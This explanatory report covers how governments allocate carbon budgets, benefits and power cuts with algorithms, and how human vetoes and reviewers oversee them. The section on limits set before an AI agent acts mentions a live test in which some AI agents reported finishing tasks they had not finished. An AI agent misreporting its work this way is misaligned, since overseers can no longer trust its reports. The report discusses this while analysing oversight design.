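Germany's highest court has ruled on which decisions about carbon budgets a parliament must make itself. In *Neubauer*, several young people, including Luisa Neubauer, challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The act required Germany to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual limits up to that year. It mostly left later limits to the government, which was to set them by decree in 2025.

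The Federal Constitutional Court decided the case in March 2021. It relied partly on an official advisory council's estimate of Germany's share of the global carbon budget, based on population. The estimate was 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, for a two-thirds chance of keeping global warming below 1.75°C. The Court calculated that the act's limits would leave less than 1 billion tonnes after 2030, under a year and a half of emissions at the 2019 rate.

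Nearly everything people do causes emissions, including driving, heating a home and running a business. If Germany uses most of its carbon budget by 2030, the state may later have to restrict these freedoms suddenly and severely. The Court held that the act already endangered the complainants' future freedom, so parliament had to spread the burden more fairly over time. It did not hold that the 2030 target was too weak to be lawful, and it accepted that the 6.7 billion figure was uncertain.

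The Court also objected to how the act delegated the limits for the years after 2030. Parliament had to settle the essentials itself, either by setting the annual amounts or by giving the government much more detailed instructions for doing so. The judges were concerned with ministers, but their reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to software, because a parliament that may not give ministers an open-ended power to divide the budget could hardly let them give that power to an optimiser.

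Parliament had until the end of 2022 to fix the law and did so within months. It raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a 2040 target of 88%, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Like the judges in *Mazibuko*, the Court did not choose any number itself, but its ruling still had a large effect.

### The UK's Seventh Carbon Budget

The UK sets a legal limit on its greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, 12 years before the period begins. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends a level. *Analysis*, by Smeeton for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a think tank that supports climate action, explains that the government may choose a higher or lower limit and that both Houses of Parliament must approve it. If the government departs from the committee's advice, it must publish its reasons.

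In February 2025 the committee recommended a carbon budget for 2038 to 2042. In June 2026 the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed setting the budget at the recommended level of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 87% below 1990 levels. The figure covers all greenhouse gases. According to Beament, in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*, the committee based its advice on what it considered deliverable and cost-effective. Households would need to replace boilers with heat pumps, switch to electric cars and eat less meat and dairy, though Smeeton points out that the advice would not force anyone to change their diet.

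The House of Lords debated the order on 23 June. It voted 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret to its approval, citing higher energy prices and lost industry among other complaints, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The vote was a defeat for the government but did not block the order. Lord Deben, a Conservative and former chair of the Climate Change Committee, voted against his party's amendment.

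The Commons approved the order the next day by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that every Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru MP who voted supported it, while every Conservative and Reform UK MP who voted opposed it. That is more scrutiny than the sixth budget received in 2021, when a small committee of MPs considered it without a full Commons debate.

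Parliament could therefore veto a number that began as expert advice, but it couldn't change the number, because orders of this kind can't be amended. An MP who wanted 600 million tonnes had to either approve 535 million or reject the order. The modelling behind the number was also hard to challenge in a short debate. A junior minister, Katie White, told MPs that the analysis was "remarkably clear" in favour of staying on the path to net zero, according to Westminster Brief (2026). techUK's *UK government proposes seventh carbon budget* reports that the government's impact assessment estimated the investment needed at about £880 billion over 25 years and the net benefit at £865 billion. The costs mostly come early and the benefits late, so the net benefit is sensitive to the discount rate.

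The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said in *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* (2026) that the government chose this level partly because it was consistent with the 1.5°C goal. Whether it is consistent depends on how the remaining global carbon budget is shared between countries. The UK has a little over 0.8% of the world's people, so an equal share of the remaining 150 billion tonnes would be about 1.3 billion. The UK's fifth carbon budget alone, for 2028 to 2032, allows 1,725 million tonnes of all greenhouse gases. If carbon dioxide remains about four fifths of the total, that budget allows roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of it, which already exceeds the equal share. A cost-minimising pathway allows the UK more, and nobody voted on which rule to use.

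The UK met its first three carbon budgets with 1%, 14% and 15% to spare, according to the UK government's *Carbon Budgets*. The recession after 2008 and the covid pandemic probably helped. The later budgets are much tighter. BusinessGreen's *'Climate climbdown'* (2026) reports a warning from campaigners in October that decisions due on an oil field, electric car targets, Heathrow airport and heat pump funding could together breach them.

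The 535-million-tonne budget also leaves open how much of the cut will come from drivers, farmers or steelworks. That is left to a delivery plan, which the government must publish as soon as is reasonably practicable. It had not done so when it last updated its guidance in July. Toby Perkins, chair of the Commons environmental audit committee, asked ministers to make fairness central to the plan and keep the public's consent. Some governments have put choices like these to climate citizens' assemblies.

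### Personal carbon allowances

A government could instead divide the national budget directly among its people. Under a personal carbon allowance, every adult receives the same number of free carbon units each year, and the number falls as the national budget shrinks. People hand over units as well as money when they buy petrol, gas or electricity and, in some versions, flights. Anyone who runs out can buy more from people who have units left.

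Suppose each person gets a carbon allowance of four tonnes and the market price is £50 a tonne. Amina has no car and uses three tonnes, so she sells one and makes £50. Brian drives to work and heats a large house, uses six tonnes, and has to buy two for £100. Total emissions stay within the limit because every tonne Brian buys is one that somebody else didn't use.

The UK environment department, Defra, studied the idea and published its results in 2008. It found no insurmountable technical obstacle, but concluded that the idea was ahead of its time, both in public acceptability and in the technology needed to bring costs down. It estimated that a scheme would cost £700 million to £2 billion to set up and £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run. Research for the department found that about 70% of households in the poorest three tenths of the population would have units to spare. The remaining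 households in that group, roughly three in ten, could lose, such as a pensioner in a draughty rural house.

In 2020 the Finnish city of Lahti tried a much smaller version, called CitiCAP, which covered only travel. Volunteers installed an app that used their phones' sensors to work out whether they were walking, cycling, driving or on a bus. Each received a weekly carbon budget that took account of personal circumstances. Those who stayed under it earned virtual money to spend on things like bus tickets, and nobody had to pay for going over.

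Uusitalo and colleagues reported in *Using personal carbon trading to reduce mobility emissions* (2022) that just over a third of users who answered a survey said the app had led them to cut their travel emissions. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the users had volunteered, the rewards were small, and the pandemic was changing everybody's travel at the same time. The trial also can't show how people would react to a compulsory limit. It is more convincing as a test of the technology, because it showed that a phone can keep this kind of account without its owner having to record every journey.

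In *Personal carbon allowances revisited* (2021), Fuso Nerini and colleagues argued that technology had made personal carbon allowances feasible. Smart meters now record household energy use, and phones can track travel. AI could fill gaps in the data, estimate emissions that nobody measures directly, such as those from food, and advise people on how to stay within their allowance. They also argued that the pandemic had made the public more familiar with tracking apps and with limits on individual behaviour for the common good. They suggested that the first schemes might suit technologically advanced countries with strong public concern about the climate.

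The argument about cost is persuasive, since a system that uses existing meters and phones should be cheaper than one built from scratch in 2008 would have been. The argument from the pandemic seems weaker. Many people accepted tracking and restrictions because they expected them to end, but a carbon allowance would have to last for decades.

Privacy is a serious problem because the records would show where people go, when they are at home and possibly what they eat. Police, insurers and divorce lawyers might want to see them. A scheme limited to fuel and electricity would need much less data than one that tracked every journey and meal, but it would cover fewer emissions.

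An equal allowance can also be unfair to people with unequal needs. Someone who needs a warm house because of an illness or lives far from a bus stop will have to use more. Designers also disagree about whether children should get units. If they get none, a family of five faces the same problem as the large households in Phiri. Software could adjust each allowance for need, but families might then have to prove that its estimate was wrong.

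Whether the scheme is coercive depends on what happens when someone's units run out. If people can always buy more, the rich can emit as much as they like, and the poor may have to choose between heat and food. If they can't, the state in effect forbids people who have run out to drive to work or turn on the heating. A guaranteed minimum for heating and essential travel would prevent the worst cases, but the government would need to reserve part of the national carbon budget for it.

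A carbon tax with equal payments to every adult would be a simpler way to get the same financial result. Suppose the government taxes carbon at £50 a tonne and pays every adult £200 a year from the proceeds. Amina pays £150 and gets £200, so she is £50 better off. Brian pays £300 and gets £200, so he is £100 worse off. These are the same as their gains and losses under the allowance, but the government can collect the tax from fuel companies without knowing anything about Amina or Brian. The tax wouldn't guarantee a limit on total emissions, but the government could guarantee one by capping the fuel companies' sales.

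Supporters reply that people respond more strongly to a visible personal budget than to a slightly higher price. The case for collecting the extra data depends entirely on this claim, which may be true, but Lahti's survey is too weak to establish it. No country or city is known to run a mandatory scheme.

### Climate spending in California

Governments also decide where to spend climate money. California raises billions of dollars by auctioning carbon permits to polluters, and under a 2016 law at least a quarter of the spending must go to projects in disadvantaged communities. The state identifies most of these with CalEnviroScreen, an allocation algorithm that scores about 8,000 neighbourhoods (census tracts). The version in use since 2021 has 21 indicators, including air pollution, poverty and emergency visits for asthma. It combines them into a pollution score and a score for residents'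 vulnerability, each out of 10, and multiplies the two. Tracts in the top 25% qualify as disadvantaged.

All of this is public, so Huynh and colleagues could rebuild the whole model in *Mitigating allocative tradeoffs and harms in an environmental justice data tool* (2024). They then tested how sensitive it was to choices for which the state had reasonable alternatives, including how to put the indicators on a common scale, how to combine them and which health measures to use.

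Suppose one tract scores 9 for pollution and 4 for vulnerability, and another scores 6.2 for both. The second tract ranks higher if the state multiplies the scores (38.4 against 36), but the first ranks higher if it averages them (6.5 against 6.2). There are sensible arguments for both methods, and if only one place is left above the cut-off, the choice of method determines which tract gets it.

Huynh and colleagues found that 16.1% of tracts, or about 1,300 neighbourhoods, could gain or lose disadvantaged status through small changes of this kind. They estimated that the status increased a tract's funding by 104%, with a plausible range of 62 to 145%, which came to an extra $2.08 billion across the state over four years. That sum is the total effect of being on the list, so switching to another reasonable model would move less money. But an arbitrary choice about arithmetic could still roughly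 halve or double the funding of a neighbourhood near the cut-off.

The choice of indicators can also disadvantage particular groups. Immigrants may be less likely to go to an emergency department, so measuring asthma by emergency visits can underestimate illness where they live. Using an asthma survey instead would help some of these neighbourhoods but push others off the list, since only a quarter of tracts can qualify. Huynh and colleagues warn that someone who understood the model could choose a defensible version because it sent money to areas they favoured.

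They suggest accepting a tract if any of several reasonable models would select it, and having an outside committee of experts and community leaders review the choices. California already does something similar to a limited extent, as it let tracts that had qualified under the previous version keep their status when it adopted the current one. A longer list protects people near the cut-off from arbitrary exclusion, but each neighbourhood on it gets less if the budget stays the same.

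## What a working veto consists of

Parliament had the chance to reject the UK's seventh carbon budget 12 years before it takes effect. An official who wants to stop a power cut or the cancellation of a food card has far less time and will need more than the legal right to say no.

### The parts of a veto

A veto needs someone to hold it, information to act on, a trigger, a time limit, a fallback state and someone to review its use. For software like Telangana's, which checks food card holders against car records, the parts might look like this:

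| Part | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The district food officer can suspend all cancellations | Staff who spot a problem can only report it |
| Information | A daily count of cancellations in each village, with the matched records | Nobody notices until families complain |
| Trigger | Home visits show that more than 5% of a sample of cancellations were wrong | The officer has to argue each case from scratch |
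| Time limit | 14 days, after which she must give reasons to renew | A short pause can quietly become permanent |
| Fallback state | Existing cards stay valid while officials visit homes | Families get no cheap rice while the software is off |
| Reviewer | An outside auditor examines each suspension and each request she turned down | She can abuse the power or never use it |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the holder's job into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, the officer needs the relevant facts and has to notice and understand them. To intervene, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be practical at that moment. She may have the legal power to suspend cancellations but no login that lets her use it. Or she may fear that her manager will blame her for every ineligible family that keeps a card. She is then responsible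 for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

One person rarely sees enough to oversee a system alone. A clerk who handled Bismillah Bee's file would have seen one false match, while an analyst with 10,000 files might notice that the software fails mostly on common names. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single results from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The clerk needs a way to pass the match on to the analyst, and the analyst needs the power to get the software changed. But dividing oversight can weaken it. When the team applied its framework to hiring, it found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave problems to the other.

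### Automatic load shedding

Some decisions happen too fast for any of these people to veto. An electricity grid runs at a steady frequency, 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. If a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole network. To prevent this, relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it drops to a set level.

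In continental Europe the first stage cuts 5% of total demand at 49 hertz, according to the European Commission's draft *Commission Regulation (EU) establishing a network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016). If the frequency is falling by half a hertz per second, it reaches 49 hertz two seconds after the power station fails. An older standard from SERC, the reliability body for the south-eastern United States, set a minimum delay of six cycles, or a tenth of a second, between the frequency reaching the set level and the signal to disconnect, which is too short for an official to read an alert.

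People can still veto the rules beforehand. The main standard in North America is *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It requires planners to design a scheme that keeps the frequency within limits in simulations where generation falls short by up to 25% of demand, and to repeat the simulations at least every five years. Before finalising the scheme, planners must answer written comments from the companies that own the equipment and give reasons for any change they refuse. If part of the grid breaks away and its frequency drops low enough to set off the relays, planners have a year to assess how the scheme performed and two years to plan fixes for any design weaknesses. In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) also requires network operators to test the relays.

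Several bodies could have blocked the standard. The board of WECC, which covers the western grid, approved it in March 2020. NERC's board adopted it that August, and NERC then submitted it to the federal regulator. In the north-east, NERC's *PRC-006-NPCC-2* has tables of the frequency thresholds, operating times and amounts of load to cut, so a reviewer can check the rule long before a relay applies it.

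This is a fairly complete veto, but it protects the grid rather than any particular customer. The simulations test frequency and voltage, and planners don't have to answer comments from residents. Somebody has to choose which feeders (the lines that supply each neighbourhood) the relays will cut first. If the choice never changes, the same people lose power every time, and their complaints always come too late. European operators must at least list high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them. A city could go further by publishing the order in which its feeders will be cut and rotating it every few months.

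Baum and Laux describe a similar case, emergency braking in a self-driving car. The driver can't correct the braking while it happens, but somebody can set its sensitivity in advance. They also point out that the length of a delay matters less than whether a person can act before the result takes effect. An aid office could collect a week's refusals and release them only after a review on Friday. The reviewer could still block any of them, and she might notice a pattern she would miss when reading one file at a time. Rotating power cuts fall between these two cases, since an operator usually has minutes or hours to change which district loses power next.

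### What happens when the system stops

Stopping a system can do more harm than leaving it on. Halting a disconnection keeps a household supplied, but a veto that shut down all the software behind South Africa's distress grant would leave roughly 8 million people without their payments. A better veto would suspend only the checks that remove people from the grant, so everyone who received it last month would still get it.

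Suspending the removals costs money, but it usually does less harm than going ahead. If the checks flag 10,000 recipients and half of them are entitled, suspending the removals for a month means 5,000 wrong payments of 370 rand, or 1.85 million rand. Going ahead means that 5,000 people lose money they are owed and may need for food. A government can absorb its loss much more easily than they can.

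In an electricity shortage, an operator who halts one cut must cut someone else's supply instead. Switching off automatic load shedding could bring down the whole network, so a plain stop button would be dangerous. An operator who distrusts the scheme therefore needs a different rule that engineers have already tested.

A fallback state also takes staff and money. In Telangana, the obvious alternative to the software was a home visit, but about three months after the Supreme Court ordered field checks, the state had processed fewer than half of the applications it had received. Officials will hesitate to use a fallback that they expect to take a year.

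### The Right-to-Override

Mushkani's Right-to-Override proposal covers all six parts for power grids, traffic lights and the heating and ventilation of buildings, whether a city runs them or a contractor does. Despite the name, it is mainly a system of vetoes, because it suspends the algorithm instead of correcting single results. It has three levels:

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest pause |
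|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city controller | Unequal harm, poor access or poor service beyond a set threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident can request an override, but only the controller or the board can order the two longer types, and they must cite a measurement that crossed its threshold. Engineers may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. Every override requires a public notice, machine-readable logs and a report afterwards. A board hold also requires a plan to reduce the harm. The board publishes statistics every year.

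The limits seem sensible. Four hours is long enough to wake a senior official, and 72 hours covers a weekend. But the proposal has no rule for a hold that runs out before the city has fixed the problem. The algorithm would presumably restart, so an operator who disagreed with the board could wait out the 30 days. A stronger version would keep the algorithm off until the board had approved the repair, though the board would then need enough public legitimacy to hold that power.

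The main trigger is the disparity ratio, which is the protected group's percentage loss divided by everyone else's. Mushkani sets the threshold at 1.2. If everyone else loses 10% of the electricity they need, a 12% loss for the protected group reaches the threshold. Other triggers include a predicted hazard rate of one per 10,000 hours (about 14 months), 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day (for example, because a lift is out of service), and a service-quality threshold that varies by service.

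A ratio can mislead when losses are very small or very large. If the protected group loses 0.2% and everyone else loses 0.1%, the ratio is 2, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. If everyone loses 80%, the ratio is 1, even though ventilators would stop. A guaranteed minimum addresses the problem of large losses, and Mushkani's power simulation includes a separate trigger for when protected feeders approach their minimum service.

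A program called a gate connects the triggers to the fallbacks. At each step, the controller proposes an action, such as a list of feeders to cut, and the gate calculates the measurements. If they are all within their limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the gate works out which level applies, logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and switches to that level's fallback. It then starts a timer and opens a review.

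On a literal reading, the gate applies the fallback by itself, even at the two levels where the policy calls for a decision by the controller or the board. The power simulation makes a new decision every 15 minutes, which is too often for a board to meet. The best way to reconcile the gate with the policy is probably to let the gate switch to the fallback immediately and have people decide when the algorithm may return. That way, nobody has to spot the problem in time, and people have time to think before they decide.

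Mushkani would keep the thresholds in the same version-controlled files as the software, so that every change leaves a record. The record matters because someone could disable most of the veto by changing a threshold from 1.2 to 6, without repealing any rule.

### Fallback states

The proposal allows only fallbacks that the city has tested in drills and simulations. For electricity, the fallback rotates cuts between areas, limits the disparity ratio and exempts clinics and lifts. It also stops using machine learning to choose which power stations run (dispatch), and follows a fixed list of contingencies so that the grid can survive the loss of any one component. Traffic lights go back to fixed timings with a walk signal in every cycle. Before launch, the city would run the new controller in "shadow mode", in which its decisions have no effect, to check that the measurements and alerts work.

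In buildings, the fallback keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24°C. Mushkani simulated a community centre whose software turned the heating down at 8 p.m., although older people stayed until 10. When staff recorded that the building was still in use, the override removed both cold hours and used 77 kilowatt-hours more, about 1% of the building's energy. Human overrides help most in cases like this, when staff know something the software doesn't and the correction uses little extra energy.

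### What the lemma proves

Mushkani also offers a short proof, or lemma, about the electricity fallback. It starts from a rule that the protected group's percentage loss may never exceed 1.2 times everyone else's in any single interval. It concludes that the ratio for the whole period must then be at most 1.2 as well. This sounds obvious, but it isn't always true. In the example below, both groups lose the same percentage in each hour:

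| | Protected group | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1, all lose 50% | Needs 30, loses 15 | Need 30, lose 15 | 1 |
| Hour 2, all lose 10% | Needs 10, loses 1 | Need 90, lose 9 | 1 |
| Both hours | Loses 16 of 40 (40%) | Lose 24 of 120 (20%) | 2 |

The protected group does worse overall because it needs most of its electricity in the hour with the deepest cuts. The proof adds up the losses and the needs separately, which is safe if the two groups' needs stay in the same proportion, but they may not. People with medical conditions might need heating at 6 p.m. in winter, when the grid is shortest of power, while offices and shops use more at midday.

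A city could fix this by tracking the ratio over the whole period and cutting the protected group less as the running total approaches 1.2. Even then, the guarantee would apply only while the fallback was running, as Mushkani acknowledges.

### The load-shedding simulation

In Mushkani's simulated day of power cuts, the protected group is customers with medical or accessibility needs. These are the full results, with the cuts in megawatt-hours:

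| | Ordinary controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 49.72 | 14.22 |
| Everyone else | 26.78 | 62.29 |
| Total | 76.51 | 76.51 |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

These figures imply that everyone else needs about three times as much electricity as the protected group, which therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of demand. The ratio of the two groups' losses relative to need equals the protected group's loss divided by everyone else's loss, multiplied by k, where k is everyone else's need divided by the protected group's. For the ordinary controller, 49.72 ÷ 26.78 is 1.857, so k is 5.61 ÷ 1.857, or about 3.02. The override figures give the same k, since 14.22 ÷ 62.29 is 0.228 and 0.69 ÷ 0.228 is about 3.02. The protected group took 65% of the cuts under the ordinary controller and 19% with the override.

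The 1.2 limit explains only part of this improvement. With these group sizes, the protected group could still lose nearly 22 megawatt-hours at a ratio of 1.2. The further fall to 14.22 probably comes from the feeders that the fallback reserves for protected customers.

Everyone else's losses more than doubled. From their side the final ratio is 1 ÷ 0.69, or 1.45, so the fallback would trigger an override if they were the protected group. Putting more of the cuts on people who can cope with them better is reasonable, but it goes beyond equal treatment, and a city should tell residents so before adopting the rule.

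In the simulation, the fallback shares the cuts better than the ordinary controller and cuts no more in total, so a city would have no obvious reason to switch the controller back on. But the total is the same only because Mushkani fixed it in advance. A real fallback might need deeper cuts or more expensive generation, and an official deciding whether to extend a pause from four hours to 72 would need to know how much deeper or more expensive.

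The proposal has had no field trial. City staff and community groups helped choose the measurements and rehearse the procedures, but they did not endorse any of the numerical thresholds, which Mushkani presents as illustrations. The size of the improvement also depends on how unfair the ordinary controller was, so a city whose cuts already had a ratio of 1.3 would gain much less.

Mushkani also warns of strategic overrides. A well-organised suburb could ask for an override after every power cut, hoping to push the cuts onto a district that never complains. Having to cite a measurement makes that harder. But an operator could game the measurement by holding the protected group's average at 1.19 while a few streets in the group lost power all day. Publishing the losses for each feeder would help residents catch this.

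### Limits set before an AI agent acts

Mushkani's gate suits a controller that makes the same kind of decision over and over. An AI agent in a welfare office, by contrast, might read a claim, search three databases, write to an employer and close the file, and do this for hundreds of people an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and that a review of overall results may come only after people have been harmed. They propose that the person in charge also set the terms in advance, in a document they call a normative agenda.

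The agenda has four kinds of content. For an agent that renews food cards, it might look like this:

- Purpose: renew the card of every family that is entitled to one.
- Authorisation boundaries: the agent may renew a card but never cancel one.
- Considerations: a missing record is more likely to be a gap in the database than a sign of fraud.
- Escalation triggers: pass the case to a caseworker if two databases disagree, or if requests for extra documents start to cluster in one village.

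The official then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that manages a research leader's calendar. Each meeting it declines is easy to justify, but by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students, whom she particularly wanted to see. A food-card agent could cause similar harm by asking for another document whenever a name is spelled two ways. Each request would be reasonable, but over a month most of them might go to speakers of one language, some of whom would give up.

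The agenda has to record the reasons behind its rules, so that people can argue with them. The official must be able to read the agent's record, so it can't contain more justifications than a person has time to read. She must also be able to change the agenda quickly, without retraining the model. Baum and colleagues say that if a high-risk agent can't meet these conditions, its owner should postpone using it. They cite a live test by other researchers in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An inspector of food cards should therefore check the card database rather than rely on the agent's account of its work.

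Automatic load shedding is an older and much simpler form of the same idea. It works because a relay has a set threshold, such as 49 hertz, and engineers can test whether it trips there. An agent has to interpret an instruction such as "be careful with large families", and may interpret it differently from the official who wrote it. The most important limits should therefore be enforced outside the agent. If the agent's account has no permission to cancel a card, the agent can't cancel one through that account, however badly it misreads the agenda. The "red line" around people's livelihoods that the UAE minister described at a conference would be much more convincing as a restriction of this kind.

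Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever sets the agenda owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question. If the agent failed to follow a sound agenda, the company that supplied it also owes an explanation, but she still owes hers in full. This would help a family that loses its food card, because officials could not blame the computer and refuse to explain further.

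However, Baum and colleagues consider only a single person in charge of an agent. They leave out institutions and shared oversight, and a welfare agency normally involves both. A minister sets the purpose, a manager writes the boundaries and caseworkers handle the escalations, so each can send the family to somebody else. Baum and colleagues also admit that agendas and inspections can become "oversight theatre", with all the right documents but no effect on what the agent does. An agency could reduce both risks by naming one official who must answer the family and can change the agent's limits.

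## How well human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors

An official with a fully working veto can still use it badly. Automation bias may lead her to approve a wrong result. She may also reverse a correct one, especially if she has seen the software make mistakes and stopped trusting it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Whether her review helps depends on how often she makes each error and how often the software is wrong.

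### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a benefits system makes 100,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Officials review them all and reverse 40% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones. They fix 800 errors but create 2,940, so the total rises from 2,000 to 4,140, even though the officials were about 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

That isn't good enough because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that officials reverse, and f the share of right decisions that they reverse, a review reduces the number of errors only if

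e × c > (1 − e) × f.

If officials correct 40% of the software's errors (c) and wrongly change 3% of its correct decisions (f), their review breaks even when the software is wrong about 7% of the time. Below that error rate, the review creates more errors than it fixes. If the software were wrong 10% of the time, the same officials would fix 4,000 errors and create 2,700 in every 100,000 decisions.

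The result changes if officials may only reverse refusals. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions are refusals, and half of the 2,000 errors are refusals of people who were entitled to the money and half are payments to people who weren't.

| | No review | Review of everything | Review of refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled people refused | 1,000 | 2,970 | 600 |
| Ineligible people paid | 1,000 | 1,170 | 1,570 |
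| All errors | 2,000 | 4,140 | 2,170 |
| Files to read | 0 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Having officials review every decision nearly triples the number of entitled people who don't get the money, because officials wrongly reject 2,370 people whom the software had correctly approved. Officials who can only overturn refusals can't make this mistake, and they have five times as long to spend on each file.

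The total number of errors still rises slightly, because 570 more ineligible people get paid and only 400 more entitled ones do. So the rule is worth having if refusing an entitled person is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as paying an ineligible one. For food money, it almost certainly is. The rule works less well when the number of places is fixed, because in a ranking like Jordan's, each family a reviewer adds displaces another unless the agency reserves some places.

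These percentages are invented, and few agencies know their own. The research gives some idea of what affects them.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to imitate a job. To imitate a loan, they received some money, which was then tripled, and chose how much of it to give back.

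The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each picked one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

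The professionals were as likely to follow discriminatory advice as fair advice. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair models removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic models reversed the gender bias, putting women at a disadvantage.

The professionals picked up the model's prejudice even though they often went against its advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

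The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

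The study partly applies to public allocation. A housing officer choosing between two families for one flat faces a similar task. The experiment suggests that telling her the software may be biased wouldn't do much, though an agency might be tempted to rely on such a warning because it is cheap. The interviews also fit what happened in South Africa, where the agencies running the distress grant put their budget ahead of the people who qualified.

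But the professionals saw only the facts that the generic models used, so they could not catch a factual mistake such as a car registered to the wrong Syed Ali. The experiment therefore tests whether people correct a bias in how a model weighs the facts, and provides little evidence about whether they would notice that the facts were wrong. The professionals also never had to face the people they turned down, who stood to lose only a few euros.

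### Policies that take review for granted

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green found that policymakers rarely cite any evidence that human oversight works.

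"The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" raises a different objection to each of three kinds of policy. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign them. When policies let people override an algorithm, they do use that discretion, but often badly. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges trusted algorithms too little, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. None of the policies reviewed in the paper precisely defines "meaningful" human input.

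Green also argues that these policies do harm, because they let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the clerk who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He would require the agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

He is persuasive about who should have to prove what. However, much of his evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can look up. An official can find out whether a widow in Telangana owns a car by visiting her, so reviewing ration cards could work much better than reviewing bail decisions.

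Human review won't catch an algorithm's errors if the official has no time to check the case in person. In 2014, Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, and gave job centre clerks the final say. The software used 24 facts about each person, and the group determined what help they could apply for. About 30% landed in the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice local offices offered them little.

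Early statistics showed that clerks changed the software's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The low rate is weak evidence that the software was accurate, since in a government evaluation 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. The clerks mostly lacked time to consider each case, and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides.

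National institutions, rather than clerks, brought about the system's end. Poland's audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019.

The EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses Poland as an example of how oversight fails. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions about how the software behaves, how people behave and how the two work together. Several of them bear directly on allocation:

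- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it.
- The software will hand unusual cases over to a person.
- Reviewers have the authority and the tools to override it.
- Explanations help reviewers to spot mistakes.
- Reviewers can make up for a defective system.

Explanations do not always help reviewers catch a model's errors, though the assumption that they do is probably the most tempting. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a model. When the model was wrong and gave a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A welfare officer might react the same way to a screen that shows "vehicle found in household".

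Reviewers who know how to do the job properly may also have reasons not to. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income people had reported to the benefits agency, and sent debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers set targets for the number they issued.

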